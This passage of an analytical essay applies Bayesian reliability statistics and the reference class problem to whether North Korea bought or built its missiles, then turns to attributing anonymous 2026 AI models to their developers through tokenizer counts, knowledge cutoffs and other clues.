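As Jose (2023) explains, it takes 22 tests without a failure to show 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and 59 to show 95% reliability at 95% confidence. Three tests without a failure show only 46% reliability at 90% confidence, because a missile that works 46% of the time has a one in ten chance of passing three tests in a row. That is slightly below the 48% average for new designs, so by this standard three successes don't rule out an average new missile.

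The FAA faces the same problem when it licenses new rockets. A rocket that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through its first five flights without a failure. Dividing failures by launches would then put its failure probability at zero. The FAA rejected that estimate because it would imply that a new rocket could fly over a city at no risk. After three successes in three launches, the FAA's own method gives a failure probability of 21%, with an upper limit of 42%.

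A Bayesian estimate spreads probability over all possible success rates and updates it after each test. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) develops one version that initially treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and r failures, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and r + 1. For three successes and no failures, the distribution's average is 4/5, or 80%, close to the FAA's 79%. The distribution gives a 34% chance that the true rate is above 0.9 and a 5% chance that it is below 0.48.

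With so few tests, the choice of prior has a large effect on the estimate. The FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* uses the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a success and half a failure to the record instead of one of each, making the average 87.5%. If an analyst instead started with the equivalent of ten earlier launches at the 48% rate, the same three successes would raise the estimate only to 60%.

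### Failures that outsiders miss

The 42% figure depends on outsiders having seen every test. Suppose they see all the successes but miss half of the failures, for instance because some missiles explode on the launch pad. If the true success rate is p, the rate they observe is 2p / (1 + p). A new design's success rate would then appear to be 65% rather than 48%, and a mature missile's 95% rather than 90%.

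Three successes in three observed tests now have a probability of 0.273 for the new design and 0.850 for the mature one. The likelihood ratio falls from 6.6 to 3.1, and the probability of a purchase falls from 42% to 26%. The ratio approaches 1 as outsiders miss more of the failures, because if they missed them all, every developer would appear to have a perfect record.

The Scud B had three accepted successes and three unconfirmed failures in 1984. The successes alone give a likelihood ratio of 6.6 in favour of a mature missile. The list in 38 North's article has about six flight tests before deployment, three of them successful, and on that record the ratio is about 21 to 1 in favour of a new design. Each failure divides the ratio by more than five, while each success doesn't quite double it, so the conclusion depends more on whether the three failures happened than on the accepted successes.

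The same list records one success in the Nodong's three tests before deployment. These results alone favour a new design by about 14 to 1, so the case for a foreign origin must depend on the small number of tests and on the physical evidence.

Iran's wartime use of the Scud B provides a much larger sample. Schiller counts at least 77 successes from 90 to 100 missiles, but the number of failures is again uncertain, and the inference depends on it. If Iran fired exactly 77 and none failed, the likelihood ratio favours a mature missile over one that works 74% of the time by more than three million to one. If it fired 100 and 23 failed, the ratio favours the less reliable missile by about 1,000 to one.

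### An experienced developer as the alternative

North Korea may have been an experienced developer using familiar technology, as Pollack suggested, rather than a beginner or a customer. If we assume such a developer would have the 74% success rate that Elleman found for the second ten tests, the probability of three flawless launches is 0.405. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, and the probability of a purchase rises from 10% to 17%.

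More tests would help, but how many are needed depends heavily on the alternative. Each result multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor, so one can calculate how many tests a mature missile would need, on average, to build up a ratio of 20 in its favour. (The average here is that of the ratio's logarithm, because the factors multiply.)

| Compared with | Each success multiplies the ratio by | Each failure multiplies it by | Tests needed for a ratio of 20 |
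|---|---|---|---|
| A new design (48%) | 1.88 | 0.19 | About 8 |
| An experienced developer (74%) | 1.22 | 0.38 | About 37 |

Even a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability of a purchase from 10% to only 69%. North Korea's Scud C reportedly entered service after two flights, and the Hwasong-15 had flown once when 38 North assessed it. Analysts suspect these missiles were bought because they flew so rarely, but so few flights can't show whether they were. Thirty-seven tests is about as many as the United States and the Soviet Union ran for their early long-range missiles, and a country that tested that much would no longer look suspicious.

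### Success rates change during development

A constant success rate is a poor description of a new missile, since engineers test it in order to find faults and fix them. Reliability growth models describe this improvement. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), they began with J. T. Duane, who studied tests of aircraft equipment in 1964. He found that the cumulative number of failures and the cumulative test time formed roughly a straight line when he plotted both on logarithmic scales. In the notation of NIST's *NHPP power law*, from the American standards institute, the expected number of failures by time t is:

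M(t) = a × tᵇ

If b is less than 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on. In a worked example from NIST, a machine failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test. It ran for an average of 187 hours per failure up to the last one, but the model's estimate for the end of the test is 333 hours between failures. The simple average is too low because it includes the early period, when the machine failed more often.

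Larry Crow turned Duane's observation into a statistical model in the 1970s and later adapted it to systems that work only once, such as missiles. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) describes this version, which counts trials instead of hours. In this version, the chance that flight i fails is a × [iᵇ − (i − 1)ᵇ].

Elleman's averages imply 5.2 failures in the first ten tests and 7.8 in the first 20. Fitting the formula to these two numbers gives a = 1.35 and b = 0.585. The growth slope, 1 − b, is about 0.42, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* calls typical for industry. The estimated chance of failure is 68% on the second flight, 54% on the third, 31% on the tenth and 23% on the twentieth.

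For the first flight, however, the formula gives an impossible failure probability of 135%. The National Research Council warns that the power law doesn't match physical reality near the start of testing, which is the period that matters for a missile with three tests. In another model from Hall's survey, by Lloyd and Lipow, reliability approaches a ceiling. If each flight counts as a separate stage, this model fits the same two averages with a ceiling of 82%, but it gives the first flight a negative chance of success.

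The FAA counted 16 new orbital rockets from inexperienced developers between 1980 and 2008, and 13 of them failed on their first launch. If a new missile has a 20% chance of success on its first flight and follows the power law afterwards, the chance that its first three flights all succeed is about 0.03. The likelihood ratio then rises to 25, and the probability of a purchase rises to 73%.

The constant rate of 48% therefore understates how surprising a perfect start is, but only if the three launches were the first. If the country had already flown the missile seven times in secret, the same three successes would be flights eight to ten, when the model gives a new design a success rate of about 67%. The ratio would then be 2.4 and the probability of a purchase 21%. Hidden tests weaken the evidence because outsiders don't see the failures and because engineers learn from them how to prevent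 more.

The growth models assume that reliability improves smoothly, whereas it actually jumps when engineers fix something and stays level in between. They also generally assume that only the design changes between tests, which would be false if the flight paths switched from steep to normal. The number of tests before consistent improvement begins also varies. Elleman found an average of about 16, but 11 for the American Atlas-C and D and about 21 for the Soviet R-9A. The Atlas figure excludes 17 launches of earlier prototypes.

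Crow developed a way to correct for periods in which testers reported too many or too few failures, by adjusting the number of failures to match the pattern of improvement in reliability in the rest of the data. This is sensible for an army that knows it is developing a new weapon, but it would be circular as a test of origin, because it assumes an improvement that a mature foreign missile wouldn't show.

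### Why the tests stopped

The calculations so far have treated the number of tests as given. But that number also needs explaining, since it depends on when someone decided to stop. A buyer of a proven missile may need only a few flights, to train crews, while a developer normally needs many.

Suppose half of all buyers would stop after three tests, but only one in 20 domestic developers would. The test count then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying this by the 6.6 for the results raises the probability of a purchase from 42% to 88%. If one in four domestic developers would stop after three tests, the ratio for the test count is only 2 and the probability is 59%. These shares are invented, but they show that the test count can be stronger evidence than the successes, and that its strength depends on what the developer considers good enough.

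Treating the number of tests as further evidence risks counting the same evidence twice. Hall describes Seglie's stopping rule, under which testing ends after a set number of successes in a row. If that number is three, a missile with a 90% success rate needs 3.7 tests on average, while one with a 48% success rate needs 15.5. A low test count would then favour the mature missile, but only because there were few failures, which the ratio of 6.6 already reflects. The test count provides separate evidence only if buyers and developers follow different stopping rules.

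Under the same rule, every test programme ends with three successes, whoever developed the missile. An observer who saw only the last three launches would learn nothing about the missile's origin.

North Korea doesn't seem to have followed any such rule, since it reportedly deployed the Nodong after one success in three tests. 38 North argues that the country's standards are probably much lower than those of the Cold War powers, because it has little interest in fighting a nuclear war with precise strikes on enemy forces. Even unreliable missiles bring it deterrence, prestige and a stronger position in negotiations. By Elleman's calculation, firing three missiles that each work only 40% of the time gives nearly an 80% chance that at least one arrives. This assumes that there are no missile defences and that the missiles don't share a fault. A government satisfied with those odds can stop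 testing early even if it didn't buy its missiles from abroad.

A country may also stop testing for political reasons. North Korea suspended long-range launches in early 2018, after only three flights of its intercontinental missiles. Kim Jong Un said in April that no further tests were necessary, but the suspension also helped him in talks with the United States. Diplomacy could therefore explain why there were so few flights, and an analyst who attributes this to confidence in a foreign design has to show why that explanation is insufficient.

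In NIST's model, reliability stays constant once engineers stop making improvements, so a missile that enters service after three flights keeps any faults those flights didn't reveal. Outsiders may eventually see those faults. If the missile instead works well for its users, that is better evidence of maturity than the original tests.

### Which tests count, and as what

A developer that controls what outsiders see can run ten tests in private and publish three successes. A design with a 48% success rate will have at least three successes in ten tests 93% of the time, and a mature design almost always will. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the published record is almost no evidence of who developed the system. This kind of selection is easy for AI developers but rarely possible for missile developers.

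The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. The FAA's draft circular distinguishes between a failed mission and a safety failure. A rocket that follows its planned path with a dead satellite on board has failed its mission but has not had a safety failure. If it delivers the satellite but drops debris outside the planned area, that is a safety failure even though the mission succeeded. North Korea's Unha rockets reached orbit on two of five attempts, but one satellite tumbled and didn't work, and the other appears to have malfunctioned. Those five launches include two successes if reaching orbit is enough, and apparently none if the satellite also has to work.

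In the three-launch example, counting one launch as a failure reduces the likelihood ratio from 6.6 to 0.68 and the probability of a purchase from 42% to 7%. The FAA also allows partial scores when a vehicle survives a stage at which a fault could have destroyed it. If one of the three launches counts as half a success and half a failure, the ratio is about 2.1 and the probability 19%. How a debatable launch is scored, such as one in which the missile flies well but its re-entry vehicle breaks up, can therefore affect the result more than the choice between most of the statistical methods above.

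The definition of success must also be the same for the missile and the systems it is compared with. The FAA's figures for new rockets from experienced developers include 24 first launches. Seven failed outright and four more had degraded performance, so the failure rate is 29% or 46% depending on whether degraded flights count. An analyst who scores the suspected missile generously and the comparison group strictly will find a difference that has nothing to do with origin.

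### Searching many programmes for an odd one

Unlikely records turn up regularly if one looks at enough programmes. A new missile design with a 48% success rate has an 11% chance of starting with three successes. Among ten such programmes, the chance that at least one starts that way is 69%, and among 30 it is 97%. If someone finds a perfect start by searching through 30 programmes, citing the 11% figure alone is misleading, because a search that large would almost certainly find one even if every programme were a new design.

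Bayes' rule can handle this if the prior odds describe the group the analyst searched. Suppose ten of 100 programmes bought mature missiles and 90 developed their own. On average, about seven buyers and ten developers will start with three successes. A programme picked from these 17 has a 42% chance of being a buyer, as in the original calculation. If only one of the 100 had bought its missiles, fewer than one buyer and about 11 developers would start with three successes on average, and the chance would be about 6%. A wide search usually includes many programmes that nobody had reason to suspect, so the prior odds should be lower than for a programme that was already under suspicion.

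Analysts were already studying North Korea as a military threat, so they didn't find it through a search of this kind. They also had evidence such as the markings on its Scuds. But they can still choose which of its missiles to cite. If a country develops seven types and each has an 11% chance of a perfect start, the chance of at least one perfect start is 56%. Citing the Hwasong-14's two successes without the Musudan's single success in up to eight launches would make the programme look much stranger than it was.

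Choosing what to measure creates the same problem. An analyst can look for a short test record, a perfect start, rapid progress, an odd diameter or an unexpected tank layout, and report whichever stands out. If each of these five had an 11% chance of looking odd in an ordinary domestic programme, and they were independent, at least one would look odd 44% of the time. The best protection is to specify beforehand which feature would count as evidence, and check for it in missiles that played no part in choosing it. Schiller's doubts about the Musudan are a rare example, because he published them in 2012, four years before it first flew.

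## Which developers to compare with

The 48% success rate for a new missile comes from American and Soviet programmes of the early Cold War. North Korea started later, was poorer, and had foreign missiles to study, so an analyst could reasonably compare it with another group of developers and reach a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### One case, many classes

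Every case belongs to many groups at once, and an event can be common in one group and rare in another. The English logician John Venn described this problem in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later took it up in his theory of probability. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, ten paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

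Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he must have paid. Missile analysts rarely have counts complete enough for this kind of check.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works when one class lies inside another, but it doesn't help with Scouts and Canadians, because neither group contains the other and the narrower class of Canadian Scouts includes only Alfred.

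Using Bayes' rule doesn't avoid the problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023) argues that a doctor who treats a probability as a degree of belief about one patient still has to decide which facts should constrain that belief. Likewise, an analyst who calculates a likelihood ratio for a missile has to choose which developers' success rates to use.

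### How many tests should a new missile need?

Published test counts differ by a factor of more than 30. The table shows how much this can matter for a missile with three known flights. It assumes that half of buyers would stop within three flights, and that a developer has the same chance of stopping after every flight, chosen so that the average programme has the listed length. The last column starts from a 10% chance that the missile was bought abroad and uses only the number of tests, not their results.

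| Comparison group | Typical number of flights | Source | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German A4 (the V-2) | 400 | Schmucker and Schiller | 67 | 88% |
| Early US and Soviet missiles | About 100 | Schmucker and Schiller | 17 | 65% |
| Early US and Soviet long-range missiles | About 36 | 38 North | 6.2 | 41% |
| French strategic missiles | About 24 | 38 North | 4.2 | 32% |
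| Chinese strategic missiles | About 12 | 38 North | 2.2 | 19% |

Real developers don't stop at random, and their programmes probably vary less in length than this model implies. If so, very short programmes would be rarer, which would raise all five probabilities. The answer would still depend heavily on the comparison group.

The two figures for early American and Soviet missiles are the most puzzling, since they seem to describe the same history. Differences in counting probably explain part of the gap. Elleman's review for 38 North covers ten specific long-range missiles, whereas Schmucker and Schiller give a round number for "early programs" without listing the missiles. Elleman also leaves out some prototypes. Including the earlier Atlas-A and B would raise his count of Atlas flights from 11 to 28.

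The end of testing is just as hard to define. Schmucker and Schiller point out that armies also launch missiles to check newly produced ones and train crews. The East German army alone fired about 90 Scud Bs in training during the 1970s. A count that included launches from the first few years of service would easily reach 100.

Elleman adds that the number of tests depends on how much confidence the missile's users require, so France and China may have needed fewer flights because they accepted more risk. But China's public records seem incomplete. If a dozen is an undercount, the comparison would make North Korea's short test record look more ordinary than it was.

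Foreign help also makes it a problem to use any of these countries to represent domestic development. Schmucker and Schiller note that China relied on Russia, India on the United States and France, and Pakistan on China and France, while the Americans and Soviets acquired German expertise after the Second World War. These countries' test counts therefore show how many flights a country needs when it has had some foreign help. Almost no country has developed large missiles entirely alone.

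Experience doesn't guarantee better results either. Russia was as experienced as any developer in the world, but its Bulava submarine missile had apparently failed in seven of its 12 flight tests by May 2010, a success rate of 42%. The previous section assumed a 74% success rate for an experienced developer, which made the probability of a purchase 17% after three flawless launches. With the Bulava's rate, that probability would be 53%, though one missile is a poor basis for a general rate.

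The Rumsfeld Commission studied the linked programmes of North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, the commission explains that it looked at how much these countries had helped each other past critical hurdles and how fast a determined country could progress. Iran, Iraq and Pakistan offer a different comparison from the Cold War powers because their industries were closer to North Korea's.

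Their records aren't independent, though. Schmucker and Schiller identify Iran's Shahab 3 and Pakistan's Ghauri as the Nodong under other names. If the Nodong was a finished Soviet missile, all three countries would have needed few tests, and North Korea would look normal beside the other two even though it hadn't developed the missile. The commission's group is better suited to estimating how soon a country might have a missile, by whatever means, than to deciding who developed it.

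### What counts as one missile?

An analyst also has to decide which launches belong to the same record. The Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15 had three apparent successes in three flights. As the previous section showed, that gives a likelihood ratio of 6.6 in favour of a mature foreign missile and a 42% probability of a purchase. But the Hwasong-12 had three failures and three successes in the same year. If all three missiles count as one programme, the record is six successes in nine flights:

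likelihood ratio = (0.9⁶ × 0.1³) / (0.48⁶ × 0.52³) = 0.31

The evidence now favours a new design by about three to one, and the probability of a purchase falls to 3%. The three failures came first, which further strengthens the case for a new design. Taking that order into account raises the ratio to about 29 to one under the power-law model from the previous section, with the same 20% chance of success on the first flight.

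Adding the Musudan, which succeeded once in up to eight launches, brings the record to seven successes in 17 and moves the ratio even further, to about 180,000 to one in favour of a new design. A ratio that large is a sign that the comparison has gone wrong. It is strong evidence that North Korea didn't buy all four missiles as mature products, but North Korea could still have developed the Musudan and bought the Hwasong-14.

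Pooling the missiles is therefore reasonable only to the extent that they share an origin, which is in dispute. The best reason to pool the Hwasong-12 and Hwasong-14 is that they used the same type of main engine. This reason doesn't necessarily apply to the Hwasong-15, which has a different diameter and tank layout. Leaving it out makes little difference, since the other two missiles' five successes in eight flights still favour a new design by about six to one.

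When missiles share an engine, we can pool the evidence about that engine, but not necessarily the evidence about the missiles as a whole. If the Hwasong-12's failures came from its guidance or its tanks, they are not evidence against the claim that its engine was mature and bought abroad.

North Korea's first attempt to launch a satellite, in 1998, shows how different the parts of one rocket can be. According to Schmucker and Schiller, the first stage was a Nodong. The second was about the size of a Scud, but its engine could vary its thrust, which no Scud engine can do. These two stages worked and separated, but the small third stage failed just before orbit. An analyst would record one failure if counting rockets, but two successes and a failure if counting stages.

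Even the number of rocket types is uncertain. 38 North treats North Korea's five large satellite launchers since 2006 as one Unha type with two successes. Schmucker and Schiller note that nobody has published a picture of the 2006 rocket, so it may have been a different design from the one launched in 2009. Excluding it leaves two successes in four launches. Schmucker and Schiller also group North Korea's seven missile types into "at least four" separate lines. Requiring a dozen flights for each line instead of each type would lower the expected number of flights from 84 to 48. That would weaken their argument, but 48 is still far more than outsiders saw.

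### Comparing AI developers

Few countries have built long-range missiles, so a missile analyst can list nearly every possible builder, but nobody can do that for AI models. New companies enter the field with no earlier models to compare against, and researchers take their methods with them when they change employers. In March 2026, many users attributed an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha to the Chinese company DeepSeek. It came from the phone maker Xiaomi, where a former DeepSeek researcher led the model team.

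A list of capable developers also goes out of date quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, higher than any earlier model. By 20 April 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot had released models that scored about 150 or higher. In less than nine months, the number of developers known to be able to reach that score had grown from one to at least seven.

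Attributing an anonymous model with that score to OpenAI would have been risky even in August 2025. Developers usually haven't officially released their anonymous models, and the index includes only models with enough public results. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. A developer's published record can therefore lag behind what it can do.

The lead changes even faster. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, while the 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks. A company often overtook itself, so The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is misleading for questions of origin when it describes the lead as changing hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024, and its GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads. Some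 changes were too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro, for example, passed GPT-5 by half a point, although the uncertainty in both scores was several points.

Analysts could instead group developers by how far they trail the leader, but the answer depends on how they draw the groups:

- Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.
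- Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with a range of four to 14, in another analysis by Epoch AI.
- On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports.

A Chinese model with open weights belongs to both of the first two groups. If it matched the best closed model from five months before, it would be slightly late by the four-month figure for open-weight models and early by the seven-month figure for Chinese ones. The two figures also cover different periods, so an analyst can't compare them directly.

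The estimated gap also depends on the method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the benchmark data. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would widen the gap from four months to six. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

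### Narrower classes and partial pooling

An analyst following Reichenbach might compare North Korea's missiles only with the country's own earlier rockets, but narrow classes contain little data. With two successes in five Unha launches, the estimated success rate is around 40%, but the 90% range runs from 15% to 73%, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand.

In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) argues that analysts often needn't choose between a precise figure for a broad class and a vague one for a narrow class. They can use the broad class to estimate the frequency in the narrow one, and then reason from that estimate. This works well when the narrow class is a typical part of the broad one. It is less convincing for North Korea, which analysts single out because they think its programme is unusual.

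Partial pooling is a compromise that uses both classes. The estimate for one developer is:

estimated success rate = (s + k × m) / (n + k)

Here s is the developer's number of successes, n is its number of tests, and m is the average success rate in the broad class. The value k sets how many tests' worth of weight the broad class receives. It depends on how much developers differ. If their true success rates have variance v, then:

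k = m × (1 − m) / v − 1

The more developers differ from one another, the larger v is and the smaller k is, so the estimate depends more on the developer's own record and less on the class average.

Suppose an analyst assumes that North Korea developed the Unha, Musudan and Hwasong-12 itself. Together they had six successes in 19 launches, or 32%, compared with a broad average of 48% for new designs. If success rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points between developers, k is about 10. The average then counts as 10 extra launches with 4.8 successes, and the estimated success rate for a North Korean missile is (6 + 4.8) / 29, or 37%. At that rate, the chance of three straight successes is 5%. The likelihood ratio for the Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15 rises to 14, and the probability of a purchase rises to 61%. Using only North Korea's own record, that probability would be 72%.

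When the analyst treated the three Hwasongs as one system, the Hwasong-12's failures were evidence against a mature foreign product. Here the same failures show that North Korean engineers often fail, which makes the later successes look more suspicious. Both calculations are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about how the missiles are related. An analyst has to justify the chosen assumption with evidence about the hardware, because the launch results can't show which one is right.

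Estimating k also requires knowing how success rates varied from one programme to another, but 38 North publishes only averages across the missiles it studied. The domestic rate should exclude programmes whose own origin is in doubt. Without the disputed Hwasong-12, North Korea's record is three successes in 13.

### Averages, unlisted developers and ranges

If two classes seem equally suitable, an analyst can average over them. Suppose North Korea is as likely to resemble a beginner with a 48% success rate as an experienced developer with 74%. The probability of three successes is 0.111 for the beginner and 0.405 for the experienced developer, which averages 0.258. The likelihood ratio is then 2.8 and the probability of a purchase is 24%. Averaging makes the analyst's uncertainty explicit, but the weights are still a matter of judgement.

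With enough cases, data can help resolve disagreements between two prediction models that fit the known averages equally well but differ on many individuals. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure that starts by collecting the cases in which one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. If the models predict averages of 70% and 40% for this group and the event happens 45% of the time, the first model is 25 points too high and needs correcting. Each correction reduces the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the large disagreements eventually run out.

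In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, the procedure needs up to 34,000 data points to make two models agree within five percentage points on 95% of cases. Missile analysts have a few dozen programmes, and only a small number of anonymous AI models have had their developers confirmed. Roth and Tolbert also say their method doesn't solve the problem for a single case, and an attribution usually concerns a single case.

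For AI models, an analyst should also reserve some probability for developers that aren't on the list. Suppose companies A, B and C have prior probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, with 10% left for anyone else. An anonymous model has an unusual feature found in 10% of A's models, 5% of B's, 5% of C's and 30% of other developers' models. The probability that A built the model is then 42%, and the probability that an unlisted developer did is 32%. If the analyst had considered only the three companies, the probability for A would have been 62%.

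This option is easy to include but hard to put numbers on. The 30% has to come from a broad group of other developers, and the newest of them have no record to include. The prior can come from experience, such as how often earlier anonymous models turned out to belong to a company few people had suspected. Even a rough prior is better than zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero, however badly the listed companies fit the evidence.

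Finally, an analyst can report the answers from several classes. For the three flights of the Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15, a 10% prior probability of a purchase becomes 3% if they share a record with the Hwasong-12, 17% if the alternative is an experienced developer and 42% if it is an average beginner. Partial pooling gives 61%, and North Korea's own record gives 72%. The analyst can set some of these aside by giving reasons. The 3%, for instance, applies only to the claim that North Korea bought all three missiles as finished products. The others range from 17% to 72%, too widely to say whether a purchase is more likely than not.

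## Anonymous AI models whose makers were later named

Nobody has confirmed who developed North Korea's long-range missiles, so analysts can't check which comparison group would have given the right answer. They can make that check with anonymous AI models, because the developers often come forward within days and people's earlier guesses stay online.

OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have all tested models anonymously on OpenRouter, according to 极客公园, and Chinese companies increasingly did the same in 2026. Hindustan Times lists ByteDance and Sea among the companies that launched models this year without claiming them at first. Anonymity lets a developer see how people judge a model without knowing the brand, and the mystery brings free publicity.

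The table lists six releases of 2026 whose developers later came forward. The entry for Owl Alpha comes from the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

| Model | Appeared in 2026 | Leading guesses | Evidence behind them | Actual developer | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tokenizer, expected release date | Z.ai | 5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | DeepSeek | Size, context length, knowledge cutoff, expected release date, reasoning style | Xiaomi | 7 |
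| HappyHorse | April | No record found | – | Alibaba | A few |
| Elephant Alpha | April | No record found | – | Ant Group | Unknown |
| Owl Alpha | Unknown | No record found | – | Meituan | Unknown |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai, then also Microsoft | Tokenizer, server errors, video handling, writing style | Z.ai | 6 |

The developers' names come mostly from the companies themselves. OpenRouter's pages for Pony, Hunter and Elephant Alpha now link each one to the model its developer later released. A company that falsely claimed a model would also risk being contradicted by the real developer.

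Good records of outsiders' guesses exist only for Pony, Hunter and Ox Alpha. The leading guess was right for Pony and Ox and wrong for Hunter.

### Pony Alpha's tokenizer

Two days after Pony Alpha appeared, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) tried to identify it by its tokenizer. The service reports how many tokens each request uses, but the total includes hidden instructions that the provider adds. To get around this, one can send a short prompt, send it again with an extra word, and compare the totals. If "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, the extra word takes up four tokens. Running likely developers' public tokenizers on the same word then shows which ones also give four.

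davedean did this with 17 strings and four tokenizers. These are some of the more informative results:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen digits | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| A control marker used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

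GLM-4's tokenizer matched on 16 of the 17 strings, compared with 11 for Qwen2.5 and 10 each for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Six of the strings, such as "Hello, world!", gave the same count under all four tokenizers and so couldn't distinguish between them. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four times each.

Only the emoji string didn't match. davedean took this as a sign of a newer GLM model with a slightly updated tokenizer. The conclusion was right, but the reasoning has the same flaw as Schiller's treatment of the Musudan. If a match suggests GLM and a mismatch suggests a new GLM, the emoji test can't count against GLM.

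As davedean acknowledged, a tokenizer can identify a family of models but not a particular one. Narrowing the guess from the GLM family to GLM-5 relied on reports that Zhipu would release GLM-5 in February. Zhipu confirmed the guess five days after Pony Alpha appeared, according to Telegraph India.

davedean had also set aside OpenAI and Anthropic because both had just released new models. That shortcut worked in February but would have failed in August, when Z.ai put Ox Alpha online only six days after releasing GLM-5.3.

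### Why Hunter Alpha looked like DeepSeek

When Hunter Alpha appeared in March, many developers took it for an early version of V4, the model they expected DeepSeek to release next. TechCentral described their reasons on 18 March, the day Xiaomi said the model was its own. Hunter Alpha's profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of a million tokens. In tests by Reuters, the chatbot gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Chinese media expected V4 as early as April.

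None of these clues was specific to DeepSeek. The size and context window matched rumours about V4, not anything DeepSeek had published, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also had about a trillion parameters. Any developer that collected its training data at about the same time could have the same cutoff, and both reported cutoffs came from chatbots' answers about themselves. The expected release date was reasonable, since V4 entered preview on 24 April, but other companies were also preparing models that spring.

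The clues also overlapped. A developer building a flagship model is likely to choose both a large size and a long context window, and a model that is nearly ready in March is likely to have both a fairly recent cutoff and a spring release. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst gives DeepSeek a prior probability of 20% and considers each of the four clues three times as probable for DeepSeek as for its rivals. If the clues are independent, the likelihood ratio is 81 and the probability for DeepSeek rises to 95%. If the four clues are worth only two independent ones, the ratio is 9 and the probability is 69%. Three may also be too high for clues that so many companies could match.

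Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the strongest sign was the model's reasoning style, because it is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a model was trained. However, Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's model team, had been a researcher at DeepSeek, so the two teams may have trained their models in similar ways. Nobody has shown that this explains the resemblance, but it is a reason not to assume that a reasoning style is unique to one company.

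Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, correctly concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek's V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and seemed to have a different design. He did not name Xiaomi, the actual developer, in that assessment. One reliable difference is enough to rule out a candidate, but an analyst can name the developer only if they are already considering the right company.

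In August, after the mistake had been corrected, the newsletter item *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still treated Hunter Alpha as V4's anonymous debut and cited this as a reason to suspect DeepSeek of making Ox Alpha. An error like this raises the prior odds for the wrong company in the next case.

### Guessing from Ox Alpha's quality

According to tbreak, most guesses about Ox Alpha named Chinese companies, but some named Microsoft or Google. The maker's identity mattered to businesses sending the model their code. The US Commerce Department had added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, in January 2025. Users also couldn't be sure what happened to their data, because OpenRouter stated that the provider kept prompts, while OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, advertised that it kept nothing.

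Some people guessed who made Ox Alpha from how capable it seemed. According to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, users thought it had a "big model feel", and vague posts by Google employees led many to expect a new Gemini. OpenCode advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, and Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that people also wondered which company had so much computing power.

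Neither impression was reliable. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them when it answers. It is less than half the size of the earlier GLM-5.2. Users on the two platforms used tens of trillions of tokens in a week, far fewer than the 700 trillion that the advertised rate would have allowed, and nobody outside the company had tested whether the full capacity existed.

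### What ten coding tasks can show

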